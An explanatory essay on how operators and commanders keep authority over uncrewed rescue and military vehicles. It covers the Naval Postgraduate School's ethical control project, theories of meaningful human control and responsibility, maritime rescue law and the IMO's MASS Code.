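# Ethical control of uncrewed vehicles: how operators keep authority in rescues and other life-critical missions

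## Uncrewed vehicles, their operators and the naval research on ethical control

When a sailor falls overboard, the ship's crew can launch a drone to search for the person and stay overhead until a boat arrives. The drone is an uncrewed vehicle, meaning an aircraft, boat, submarine or ground vehicle with nobody aboard to control it (naval papers usually write "unmanned system"). Some tasks in the search are plainly work for software, such as holding altitude in a gusty wind or flying a search pattern, while deciding to launch or to call off the search is plainly work for a person. Many other tasks are harder to assign. For example, if the battery runs low while the drone is circling the sailor, turning back is both a technical routine and a decision to leave someone alone in the water.

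The two most important people are the operator, who supervises the vehicle during the mission and can give it orders, and the commander, who approves the mission beforehand and answers for its outcome. On a small vessel they may be the same person. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS), the US Navy's graduate university in Monterey, California, gave the name "ethical control" to their way of keeping both in charge. People approve a mission order that states the vehicle's tasks, limits and required permissions in a form that both people and machines can read. In the sailor-overboard scenario in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), the drone has to find the sailor, report, keep out of the rescuers' way and track the sailor until help comes. The operator can order it to stand off or can take manual control.

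### Degrees of autonomy and of supervision

Under remote control, a person steers the vehicle throughout, and the software does little more than turn stick movements into rudder and throttle commands. With supervised autonomy, the software carries out whole tasks, such as searching a square mile of sea, while an operator watches and can step in. A fully autonomous vehicle completes its mission without real-time supervision, but the decisions people made earlier, when they wrote its software and chose its mission, still govern what it does. These labels fit single functions better than whole vehicles. A drone might hold its altitude autonomously while an operator points its camera by hand and must give permission before it drops a life raft.

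Writers on military autonomy describe an operator as "in the loop" when the machine waits for approval before it acts, and "on the loop" when the machine acts unless the operator stops it. The two can feel similar on a good radio link. If the link fails, a machine that needs approval does not act, but one that doesn't need it carries on, and its operator cannot supervise it until the link returns.

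How closely anyone is watching is a separate matter from how much the vehicle can do alone. ACT's *Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report*, which came out of a 2015 meeting on crewless boats (ACT is the Alliance for Coastal Technologies, a US marine technology partnership), distinguishes three levels of supervision:

- Attended operation means continuous supervision by watchstanders who are ready to act at once. It requires constant telemetry, the stream of data a vehicle sends back about its position and condition.
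- Monitored operation lets the operator do other work, check the vehicle at regular intervals and rely partly on its alarms. The operator must still have a link good enough to take over the steering, and must be close enough to intervene.
- Independent operation involves only a periodic review. The vehicle needs a complete plan for itself and its sensors, because the link may be too poor for remote piloting and the distance too great for anyone to reach it in time.

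Remote piloting is attended by definition. At higher degrees of autonomy, ACT leaves each organisation to decide whether a vessel is attended, based on the waters, the vessel and the risk the organisation will tolerate. Even a very capable boat can have a person watching it every minute. It is dangerous to leave a boat unwatched when its plan lacks detail.

### Why nobody can hold the controls all the time

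Attended operation needs an unbroken link, which is hard to maintain at sea. The radio frequencies that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth blocks them. An antenna 20 metres above the water loses contact with a small boat with a 3-metre mast at roughly 25 kilometres. Satellites extend the range, but not reliably. In the July 2026 article *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* (the XO is the ship's second-in-command), Babick puts the question "Will it work when the satellite link drops?" near the top of the list. Babick is writing about crewed ships, where sailors can carry on without the software, but an uncrewed vehicle has no crew aboard to take over.

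Communication is harder underwater. Seawater absorbs ordinary radio signals within a few metres, so a submerged vehicle usually has to communicate by sound, which carries little data and travels at about 1,500 metres a second. Over 10 kilometres, a message and its reply spend more than 13 seconds in transit. An operator cannot steer a vehicle over such a link or receive live video from that distance.

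A naval commander may also break the link on purpose, because a transmission can reveal the position of the ship that sends it. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, the page that introduces the project's software, ties the work to Network Optional Warfare, a strategy in which ships communicate stealthily and rarely. Long missions also make supervision difficult, since a vehicle may stay on station far longer than any operator can watch it.

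The Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) project's 2017 web page, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, concludes that people can supervise autonomous vehicles ethically "without constant communications". If so, much of the supervision has to happen before launch, when the commander sets out in the mission order what the vehicle may do while nobody can reach it. The commander must therefore be able to understand and trust the order. The NPS group had been working towards a way to write such orders since the 1990s, at first for reasons that had little to do with ethics.

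### From Phoenix to ethical constraints

The group's first vehicle, Phoenix, was an underwater robot that went to sea in the mid-1990s. It was about 6 feet (1.8 metres) long and weighed about 600 pounds (270 kilograms). Its software copied the division of labour aboard a crewed submarine. The bottom layer moved the control surfaces and read the sensors, as junior crew do, and the middle layer ran tasks such as a transit or an area search. The top layer took the place of the commanding officer, a role the designers assumed needed artificial intelligence. They gave that layer a separate computer running Prolog, a language in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the machine infers what follows from them.

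Phoenix worked well in its sea tests, but its missions rested on predicate logic, the logic of statements about "all" and "some". Brutzman and colleagues recount that the group came to realize nobody can, in general, formally prove such missions correct. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can settle, in every case, whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements in predicate logic. Particular missions may still be provable, but a commander about to launch has no guarantee that theirs is among them. The group had the same concern years later, when it tried Prolog for checking mission orders and dropped it as "potentially undecidable", according to *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022).

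Aries replaced Phoenix in the early 2000s. It was somewhat larger, at 8 feet and about 1,000 pounds, with better sensors, bigger batteries and stronger thrusters, but the more important change was that it ran finite-state missions. In a finite-state mission, the vehicle is always in one of a fixed number of states ("searching area A", "returning to base"), and a fixed table gives the next state for each way the current task can end. If a mission has five tasks, each can succeed or fail, and none repeats, then it can unfold in at most 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 ways. A person can check all of them in an afternoon, and a computer can do it in an instant. The researchers checked every possible outcome of the Aries missions, which proved that they had programmed the missions as they intended.

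This reduced expressive power, but finite-state logic was still enough for every mission the group expected an autonomous vehicle to carry out. The proof establishes only that the right task follows each outcome. It does not guarantee that the sonar will find its target, or that the vehicle will correctly register a failed search as a failure.

Neither Phoenix nor Aries had any ethical limits in its mission software. The group began to consider such limits in the early 2010s, when it started thinking about experiments with larger and more powerful robots. It settled on run-time constraints, which are conditions the vehicle must keep checking during a task, such as a minimum distance from other vessels. In 2013 Duane Davis and Robert McGhee presented a paper on run-time ethics checking with George Lucas, a military ethicist. Constraints also required a third outcome for tasks, besides success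 and failure. A task ends in an exception when the vehicle is about to break a limit and has to do something else. *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (2018), published in an engineering journal, presents a method built on this three-way logic. Don Brutzman, Curtis Blais, Davis and McGhee, who wrote the paper, are the core of the project.

The 2020 report gives the fullest account. Raytheon Missiles & Defense, a weapons manufacturer, paid for it under a research agreement with NPS, and its third author, Hsin-Fu Wu, was a Raytheon systems engineer. Two of its four named reviewers worked for Raytheon and the other two for NPS, so it had less independent review than the journal paper. CRUSER, the school's robotics consortium, has also supported the work over the years.

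The research has a military purpose, and rescue was never its main object. The researchers say openly that they want to shape the development of autonomous undersea weapons. They worked through four scenarios, which they chose as unclassified stand-ins for classified ones. Two are rescues, one of the sailor overboard and one of a drifting lifeboat that a vehicle must find and stay with. In the third, pirates attack a merchant ship, and in the fourth, an enemy makes a hospital ship give off a warship's electronic signals.

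### What the project claims

The central claim is that well-structured mission orders, which software can check for errors of form and meaning, can give commanders confidence that distant vehicles "will do what they are told to do" and will not do what they are forbidden to do. The second assurance is harder to get. A commander can see whether a vehicle followed its orders by looking at what it did, but being confident that it will never do something forbidden requires considering every path the mission could take. This is why it helps to have missions that someone can test exhaustively.

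McGhee, the senior member of the group, argued in 2016 that such constraints were already possible and that there was "no need to wait" for progress in AI. He called it a moral imperative to put them immediately into the software of every robot able to do harm. Brutzman and colleagues go further and keep AI out of the top level of control, "at least at the present time", because they consider statistical pattern recognition too unpredictable for an operator to take responsibility for its results. Since a robot cannot bear blame, the person responsible must be able to understand the order and foresee its consequences.

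The claim holds only under certain conditions. The main one, which the group states in the 2022 paper, is that a robot can interpret its surroundings well enough to recognise when it is about to break a constraint. If an order forbids a boat to come within 50 metres of a swimmer, a logical check can confirm that the rule is present and that the mission has a next step if the boat is about to break it. The check can't confirm that the camera will pick out a head among the waves. The group seems to allow for this on its current project site, Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, where it promises confidence only in "qualified" vehicles. It has in mind something like the qualifications a sailor earns before standing a watch, with tests in simulation and then at sea.

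The claim assumes that lifesaving and lethal force need the same kind of supervision, a premise that sets this work apart from most writing on autonomous weapons. In both, a distant machine affects whether someone lives, and a person who may not be able to see the scene is accountable for what it does. The 2020 report therefore proposes that vehicles qualify in a single sequence, first for rescue close to the ship, then for rescue at long range, and only then for missions in which they may use weapons.

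This is persuasive as a point about machinery, because the same form of order, the same approvals and the same command to stop can serve both kinds of mission. It is less convincing about what should happen when a request for permission goes unanswered. It is usually safer for a weapon to hold fire while it waits, but a rescue drone that waits may let the sailor drown. The two kinds of mission can therefore need opposite defaults even if they share a system of supervision.

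### The project since 2021

The newer work is mostly about testing and evaluation. In a short project plan, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman and Blais (2021) argue that trials can't be repeated unless someone archives the orders, the vehicle's track and its sensor records together. They describe the project as building towards field experiments. At a public briefing in December 2021, the team proposed turning the school's field experimentation into an unclassified test range that industry and allied nations could also use.

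In March 2022 the group and its Raytheon partners presented their work at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. One Raytheon contribution described software that simulates the outcomes of possible actions and assigns them ethical values. The demonstration was a maritime search and rescue modelled on the trolley problem (the philosophers' puzzle about sacrificing one person to save several). In the NPS method, by contrast, people settle such conflicts when they write the order.

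Later that year the project drew on CNA's *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision Making* (2021), a study of what a military should consider before it hands decisions to a machine. CNA, a research organisation that serves the US Navy, collected 565 "risk elements" from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, and sorted them into 13 categories. In June 2022 the Naval Postgraduate School project wrote them into its Mission Execution Ontology, the set of logical definitions and rules that software uses to check mission orders. One entry is the question of whether the accountable person is the only one physically able to hand decisions over to the vehicle, and another is whether control can change hands without that person's authorisation. The entries are a useful checklist for a person to answer, but they are recorded as text and not yet as rules that software can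 test.

Around 2023 the project changed "unmanned" to "autonomous" in its name, so its publications appear under both names. Its site lists no briefing later than March 2022 and no vehicle in service that runs on its orders. The 2022 paper credits the approach with "tested operational maturity", but the missions that include ethical constraints have run in simulation. The group's two sea-going vehicles, Phoenix and Aries, sailed without those constraints.

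## What makes human control meaningful

A commander who approves a mission order in the morning may have no contact with the drone when it carries out the order that afternoon. Whether the commander is still in control depends on what "control" means. Most thinking on that question comes from a debate about weapons.

### A phrase from the weapons debate

An early use of "meaningful human control" is in *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns against harm from weapons. The UK government had just told parliament that people would always control its weapon systems. Yet in a 2011 note, its Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an uncrewed aircraft fire based on its sensor data, and considered that this could be legal. Article 36 answered that somebody sets the parameters of every mission, even for a fully autonomous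 weapon, so setting parameters can't be enough for meaningful control. This is a problem for anyone who relies on mission orders, since an order is a set of parameters that a person fixes in advance.

Article 36 wanted human control over each individual attack. Under its requirements, the people responsible must have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. An operator must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the consequences.

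*Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo Article 36 wrote for diplomats later that year, describes a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else. That person is in the loop but has no meaningful control. The memo also discusses sensor-fused weapons, which search a patch of ground and strike the first object that matches a stored pattern, such as the heat of a vehicle's engine. The weapon makes the final choice of target, and it could strike a school bus because that also has a warm engine. But if the patch is small and fixed and the search is short, the commander can know what else is there. Limits on area and time therefore give a person some control over a machine they can no longer reach.

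In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) trace the demand for meaningful human control to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not provide that control.

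*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks" after "meaningful human control", so readers could not tell whether they meant control over the whole weapon, its critical functions or each strike. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland supported requiring control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*. A rescue involves no attack, so human control there needs to apply to something else, perhaps the decision to stop searching an area or to leave a person alone in the water.

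### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) presents the most influential theory of meaningful human control. It draws on the philosophy of free will, borrowing John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of when people are responsible for what they do. On that account, the process that leads to an action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. A phobia can keep someone from helping a stranger even though they see good reason to help. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. The paper treats an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, and derives two conditions for meaningful human control.

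**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently in the appropriate way. Good results alone don't establish this. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies well, but it relied on snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

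**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The same person must understand both. The idea comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier choice to drink. Someone who knows the machine's limits and expects to answer for what it does also has a motive to prevent accidents.

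The relevant reasons do not have to be the operator's. For example, a self-driving car should follow the traffic laws even if its owner has a private interpretation of them. Meeting both conditions also does not guarantee a good outcome, because a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can meet them.

Neither condition requires a person to be present when the machine acts. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that commanders could keep sufficient control by following NATO's targeting procedures before launch. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and critic of autonomous weapons, insisted that a person decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept Roorda's general point that control can operate at a distance, but they doubt that following the procedures is enough to make a commander understand the weapon. On this view,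 a commander could control a vehicle through mission orders, provided that the commander understands both the vehicle and the orders.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop this kind of advance control for AI agents, programs that carry out long series of actions by themselves. They build on a distinction between proximal reasons, which bear on the next action, and distal reasons, such as plans and values, which bear on the whole activity. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly and still rush home when its passenger wanted a safe journey. They argue that if nobody can review each action as it happens, people must state the distal reasons beforehand, in a form the machine can follow and a person can later check.

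### One rescue drone, two designs

Suppose a crew launches a drone to find a sailor who has fallen overboard. The commander wants someone to keep watch over the sailor and would rather lose the drone than the person. The mission order therefore tells the drone to stay overhead when its battery runs low, unless the rescue boat has reached the sailor or the operator orders it home. The drone sends the operator its camera picture, the state of the sea, and how often its detector missed people in similar conditions during trials. The commander attended those trials and expects to answer for the outcome of the rescue.

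This design meets the tracking condition. If the boat had already arrived, the drone would turn back. If the commander had needed to save the drone for a second casualty, he or she would have given a different order, and the drone would have flown differently. The detector would usually reject a floating fender, and if it didn't, the operator could spot the mistake in the picture and correct it. The design also meets the tracing condition, because the commander knows what the drone can do and accepts responsibility for using it.

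The second design requires a human decision more often. After each area, the screen shows only "No person found. Approve move to next area?" and the operator presses "approve". Suppose the detector finds a person 90 per cent of the time in calm water but only 50 per cent in rough water, and never raises a false alarm. If there was an even chance before the search that the sailor was in the area, a failed search in calm water leaves a chance of 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 1 in 11, that the sailor is still there. In rough water the chance is 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 1 in 3, but the operator sees the same message.

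Tracking fails in this design because the operator wants to leave only if the area is probably empty, but in rough water the drone proposes leaving half the time even when the sailor is below it. Tracing also fails, because nobody understands both the detector's weakness and their own responsibility for the decision. The engineers know about the weakness but assume that the ship's crew will decide when to trust the detector. The operator knows that the decision to move on will count as theirs, but takes "no person found" to mean that nobody is there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders. Adding a second "approve" button would not give the engineers or the operator the understanding they lack.

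A well-written order can't make up for poor sensing. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of the ethics of drone swarms in disasters, cites tests in which heart-rate readings from a drone were off by 14.3 beats a minute overall, and one recording in three gave no usable result. A rule that let a drone leave a casualty when it detected no pulse would therefore fail because the drone couldn't track a pulse reliably. Longo also describes a remote triage system that uses a separate colour, violet, where it would be unethical to classify someone as dead from a distance.

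### Judgment, command and the charge of vagueness

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that United States policy avoids the word "control" and asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", partly because "control" could suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. A US delegation told a United Nations expert group that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little or no judgment if they only approved its recommended strikes by reflex. This is close to Article 36's example of the light and the button, but the delegation used it to argue against the idea of control itself.

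The Americans are right that a person can exercise judgment while designing, testing or planning, long before a machine acts. But "appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", and it leaves the machine's user a lot of freedom to decide what is appropriate. The formula becomes more useful when someone lists the judgments that must stay with people. For disaster response, Longo would let a swarm search, map and detect hazards by itself, while people decide on rescue priorities, acceptable risks to the responders, uses that affect privacy, and exceptional cases.

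Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, prefers the term "command" to "control". A military commander is responsible for how subordinates and equipment are used without directing them constantly, and Devitt wants the same relationship with autonomous systems. People struggle to supervise many machines at once, machines that act too fast to follow, and machines so slow that attention wanders. Devitt therefore suggests rehearsing missions in simulation at a speed that suits human thought, so that a commander can watch a simulated week of undersea surveillance in condensed form before authorising the mission in a written directive.

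A later paper, also titled *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), proposes dropping the term "control" altogether in favour of "command". It defines meaningful human control as direct oversight of a system's actions, with the ability to intervene. A commander would then lose control as soon as the link fails, which need not happen under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, so the disagreement is partly about what "control" means. The term "command" has the advantage of pointing to a particular person with a recognised duty. But having a commander doesn't establish whether the machine will respond to the facts, so the tracking condition is still needed.

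A more damaging objection is that the phrase is too vague to test. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* says that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". One early reply broke the concept into parts. According to Article 36's summary of their 2016 briefing, Roff and Moyes called for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with the potential for timely intervention, and accountability to a certain standard. An assessor can examine each of these separately, but someone still has to decide how reliable the technology must be.

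Researchers have also begun to measure control among people who use automation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes interviews, built around tracking and tracing, with 103 users of Tesla's driving-assistance features, which revealed gaps between what drivers expected the car to do and what it did. The same method could work with drone operators. An interviewer would ask them when they believe the drone needs their approval, then compare their answers with the mission order. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires with measurements of drivers' behaviour, as an earlier study did for firefighting robots. Measuring both perception and behaviour is sensible because people can feel in control of a machine that isn't responding to them.

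These methods can show whether a machine follows a given set of reasons, but not whether those reasons are the right ones. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that tracking "is not value neutral", and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that two people may accept their definition and still disagree about a particular system. Most people would agree on the relevant reasons in a search for one sailor, but they may disagree when there are two casualties and only one drone.

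### Who answers when something goes wrong

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". If nobody can predict or control what a machine will do, it seems unfair to hold anyone responsible for what it does. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides the replies into three groups. Fatalists think that the gap can't be closed, and deflationists think that existing institutions can cope with it. Others try to construct new forms of responsibility to fill the gap.

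Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, extended the argument to weapons. He concluded that the military use of lethal robots is inherently unethical because nobody can hold a robot accountable for its actions. The roboticist Ronald Arkin accepts that robots can't be accountable but argues that if a machine makes lethal decisions more reliably than a person, it is unethical not to use the machine. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, from the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab, describes Arkin's project to give robots an "artificial conscience" by limiting their actions in line with the Geneva Conventions and the rules of engagement.

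George Lucas, a military ethicist who worked with the NPS group, took up the reliability argument but not the artificial conscience. *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (Lucas, 2013) argues that uncrewed systems don't need to be ethical, only safe, reliable and programmed to comply with the law. Under what he calls the modified Arkin test, a machine may replace people if it follows the relevant rules at least as consistently as they would in similar circumstances. Using the machine becomes morally required if it is also expected to reduce risk to one's own people and improve compliance. Another of his precepts forbids leaving the decision to attack solely to the machine, and human operators remain accountable.

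Sparrow and Arkin are arguing about different things, since a machine can cause fewer deaths and still leave nobody responsible for the ones it causes. Both concerns apply to rescue, though Arkin's looks stronger at first. If a drone can find people whom a crew would miss, it would be hard to justify leaving it on deck because blame is unclear. But the drone may also search the right patch of sea, miss someone and move on, and if that person dies, someone still has to answer for the death.

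Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later divided the responsibility gap into four, which Longo applies to drone swarms. Three arise when nobody can fairly be blamed, when nobody can explain the decision, and when public bodies give citizens no explanation. The fourth arises before the harm, when nobody is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent it. It seems the most serious in a rescue, because the sailor is still alive at that point.

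People often fill a responsibility gap by blaming the person nearest the system for failures of a much wider arrangement. Madeleine Elish, as summarised by Longo, calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Longo also cites Ben Green's warning that rules requiring a human in the loop can encourage rubber-stamping and shift responsibility from designers and institutions to front-line staff. The operator in the second drone design is in this position. By the philosophers' standard, they lacked the understanding to be in control, but an investigator will find their approval in the log.

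One remedy, from Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, is to match each person's responsibility to their ability and authority to control the outcome. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* turns this into a check that an organisation carries out before any incident. For the drone, the organisation would ask whether the operator had a clear view of the situation, enough time, the necessary training and permission to refuse.

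### The Naval Postgraduate School's conditions

The NPS group bases its account of responsibility on naval command. A captain or admiral answers for units they may not see or speak to for days, and the group argues that the same arrangement can apply to machines. A January 2017 draft of its journal paper starts from the premise that a robot does what people tell it to do, which may not be what they meant. The authority to decide must therefore stay with qualified, well-informed people, and responsibility goes with that authority.

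The draft then sets out what a commander needs before trusting a subordinate unit, human or robotic:

- **Qualification.** The unit has the training, or has passed the tests, for the task.
- **Comprehension and acknowledgement.** It understands the task and its own capabilities, and either confirms the order or reports that it can't carry it out.
- **Awareness of status.** It can tell whether a task is succeeding or has failed, and whether the constraints still hold.

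A drone comprehends its orders only in a limited sense. Its software can read an order and reject a task that needs a sensor the drone lacks, but it doesn't grasp why the sailor matters. Most of the understanding therefore has to come from people, so the draft adds requirements for the mission order that make this possible. Operators must fully understand the order and be able to confirm that each task leads to the next as they intend. Nothing may change the order's meaning between approval and execution. The order may contain only behaviours that people already trust this particular vehicle to perform, such as flying to a waypoint or searching a marked area. If such a behaviour proves faulty, the manufacturer or programmer is responsible for the design under the draft.

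These requirements fit tracking and tracing quite well. An order that nobody can alter after approval carries the commander's reasons to the vehicle, and tested behaviours give some assurance that the vehicle will respond to the facts. A commander who understands the order and the test results can satisfy tracing. But trust in the individual behaviours doesn't automatically extend to the combination. A drone that searches and hovers well may still lose sight of the sailor when it switches between the two.

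The draft is less clear about harm that nobody expected. It bases legal or moral liability on people being able to reasonably foresee the outcomes they answer for, but it also holds a person who deploys a vehicle capable of lethal action liable for the vehicle's later actions, "even if unforeseen". These positions conflict less if "unforeseen" means only that the commander failed to think of something they should have considered. For example, a commander who never asked how the detector performs in rough water could have foreseen a missed sailor. The positions still conflict for events that no reasonable commander could have predicted, such as a hidden manufacturing defect that shuts down a drone that had passed every test.

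Checking every path through a finite-state mission reduces this problem but can't remove it, since the paths don't include everything that might happen at sea.

Baum and colleagues, writing about AI agents and not the NPS work, separate answerability, the duty to explain and justify, from blame. A person who could have taken precautions earlier against a type of harm is answerable when it occurs, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular event. Blame is appropriate only if that person cannot show that the decision was right, or that it was wrong but excusable. Several people can be fully answerable at once. In the case of the hidden defect, the commander owes the sailor's family an account of the order and the decision to launch, and the manufacturer owes one for the drone.

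On this reading, the commander answers for everything within their role but deserves blame only for what they could have foreseen. This is probably the most defensible version of the NPS position, but it differs slightly from the draft, which uses "liable", a word that usually also covers who pays compensation. Baum and colleagues leave the question of compensation open. Lucas would handle malfunctions that occur despite due care under product liability law, and reserve criminal penalties for culpable ignorance or wilful disregard of the precepts.

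Baum and colleagues also set a standard that would be hard for NPS mission orders to meet. They want instructions to preserve the reasons behind them, including how one reason can override another, and they reject a closed list of rules. An NPS constraint records the rule but not the reason for it. For example, a rule that a boat must stay 50 metres from any swimmer is presumably meant to prevent injuries, but a boat bringing a lifebuoy has to come closer. The commander can write a separate branch for that case or have the boat request instructions from the operator. If the link is down and no branch fits, the boat has only the rule to follow. This rigidity is deliberate because it makes the missions possible to check.

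Signed orders and tidy logs can also create an illusion of control in any system of advance approval, including the one that Baum and colleagues propose. A signature doesn't show whether a commander rehearsed every branch of a long order or only glanced at it. Baum and colleagues recommend that people compare what the machine did with what they had wanted, and revise the instructions before the next run. They concede that this takes regular time and attention, and that it will fail if an organisation treats it as optional.

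## Who the law puts in charge

A commander's signature on a mission order has little effect unless the law gives that person authority over the decision. At sea, the master, a ship's civilian captain, makes decisions about rescue. Military commanders decide whether to use force, subject to the law of war and national policy. The United States spent much of 2026 trying to rewrite its policy.

### The duty to rescue

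Under Article 98 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), each state must require the masters of ships that fly its flag to assist anyone "found at sea in danger of being lost". A master who learns that people are in distress must also go to them with all possible speed, so far as this is reasonable. Neither duty applies where helping would seriously endanger the ship, its crew or its passengers.

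Chapter V of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) is more detailed and places the duty directly on the master. The duty applies whatever the source of the distress report. A master who cannot go, or who thinks it unreasonable or unnecessary, must record the reason in the logbook. The search and rescue service can requisition the ships best placed to help, and the other masters may stand down once they know those ships are on their way. Another regulation forbids the owner, or the company that runs the ship, to stop the master from doing what the master professionally judges necessary for safety of life, so a manager ashore can advise on such decisions but not overrule them.

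The wording fits less well when the bridge is empty. Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship passes a person in the water at night. Its thermal camera registers a warm spot, the software classifies it as debris, and nobody ashore looks at the picture. It is hard to argue that anyone "found" this person or received information about them, so the master may not have broken the duty to rescue. The international collision regulations separately require every vessel to keep a proper lookout, and a court would probably consider that requirement first.

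When a ship has no crew or passengers to endanger, only danger to the ship itself can release the master from the duty to help. An empty ship can do less, since nobody aboard can lower a boat or pull a survivor up the side, but it can still relay the distress call, keep the person in view, light up the water and shelter a small rescue boat from the wind. These all count as assistance, so the lack of a crew would be a poor reason to enter in the log for not helping.

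A drone that flies from a crewed ship raises fewer difficulties. The master is on board, and the drone is part of the ship's equipment, like a searchlight or a lifeboat. A crew member may be the drone's operator, but the master is still the commander who answers for the rescue. Launching the drone doesn't fulfil the duty to rescue if the ship could have gone too.

### When the master is ashore

The Maritime Safety Committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. Under the Code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not aboard, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*.

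Schuler (2026), in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships*, lists three matters that an earlier IMO review left unresolved: the legal role of the master, the responsibilities of remote operators, and liability for decisions made by software. The Code at least partly settles the master's role. It covers four levels of autonomy, from a crewed ship whose software supports decisions to a fully autonomous one, and the master remains responsible at every level.

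In 2023, a working group drawn from three IMO committees agreed that every autonomous ship needs a human master. The group accepted that the master might not be aboard, but held that he or she should have the means to intervene when necessary. That is the basis for taking back control from the software. It does not require a link that never fails, so a planner still has to decide what the ship does when the master tries to intervene and can't.

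A master ashore would normally work from a remote operations centre, an office with the screens, controls and communications to run a ship from a distance. Baird Maritime's *IMO finalises new safety code for autonomous ships* lists chapters of the draft Code on connectivity, remote operations, alert management and watchkeeping, and a separate one on search and rescue. The Code is goal-based, so it sets results for a ship to achieve and leaves designers some choice in how to achieve them. The overall goal, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026), is safety comparable to a conventional vessel's. For distress, this presumably means that before the ship sails, its owner has to convince the flag state that a distress call will reach the master promptly and that the ship can do something useful about it.

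The Code is voluntary for now. The IMO plans to run a trial phase, use the results to start developing a mandatory version in 2028, adopt that version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Autonomous ships must still comply with SOLAS, according to MarineLink, so an owner who ignores the Code still has a duty to rescue. The Code applies only to large cargo ships that trade internationally, according to MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships*, so it does not cover a three-metre rescue boat, a drone or a naval vessel.

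Keeping the role of master gives investigators, courts and families a person to hold to account. It does less to ensure that this person understands the ship, which the philosophers' tracing condition also requires. A master who has poor information about the scene, or who must watch several ships at once, could easily end up in Elish's moral crumple zone.

### Rescue by a navy

SOLAS chapter V exempts warships, although it encourages governments to have them follow its rules where practicable. Article 98 of UNCLOS, which covers the duty to help people in danger at sea, has no such exemption. The United States has never ratified UNCLOS, but it belongs to the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which contains nearly the same duty. US Navy Regulations place that duty on the commanding officer, or on the senior officer present when there are several ships.

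In the Naval Postgraduate School's sailor-overboard mission, the ship's captain decides, as a civilian master would, but what counts as serious danger is different. A captain who breaks radio silence to guide a rescue drone may reveal the ship to an enemy. The rule lets the captain weigh that risk against the sailor's life but gives no formula for doing so. A mission order that settles the matter in advance should record that the captain made the choice, because a programmer or staff officer who drafted the order has no authority to make it.

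A naval vessel with nobody aboard is a harder case. UNCLOS defines a warship as one under the command of a commissioned officer, with a crew under military discipline, and lawyers disagree about whether a crew ashore is enough. Warship status affects the vessel's immunity from foreign authorities and its right to attack in wartime. It matters less for rescue, because if the vessel is a ship, the state that sent it has a duty under Article 98 whether or not it is a warship.

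### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule for armed vehicles is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. It does not cover unarmed vehicles, such as a drone that only searches and drops life rafts.

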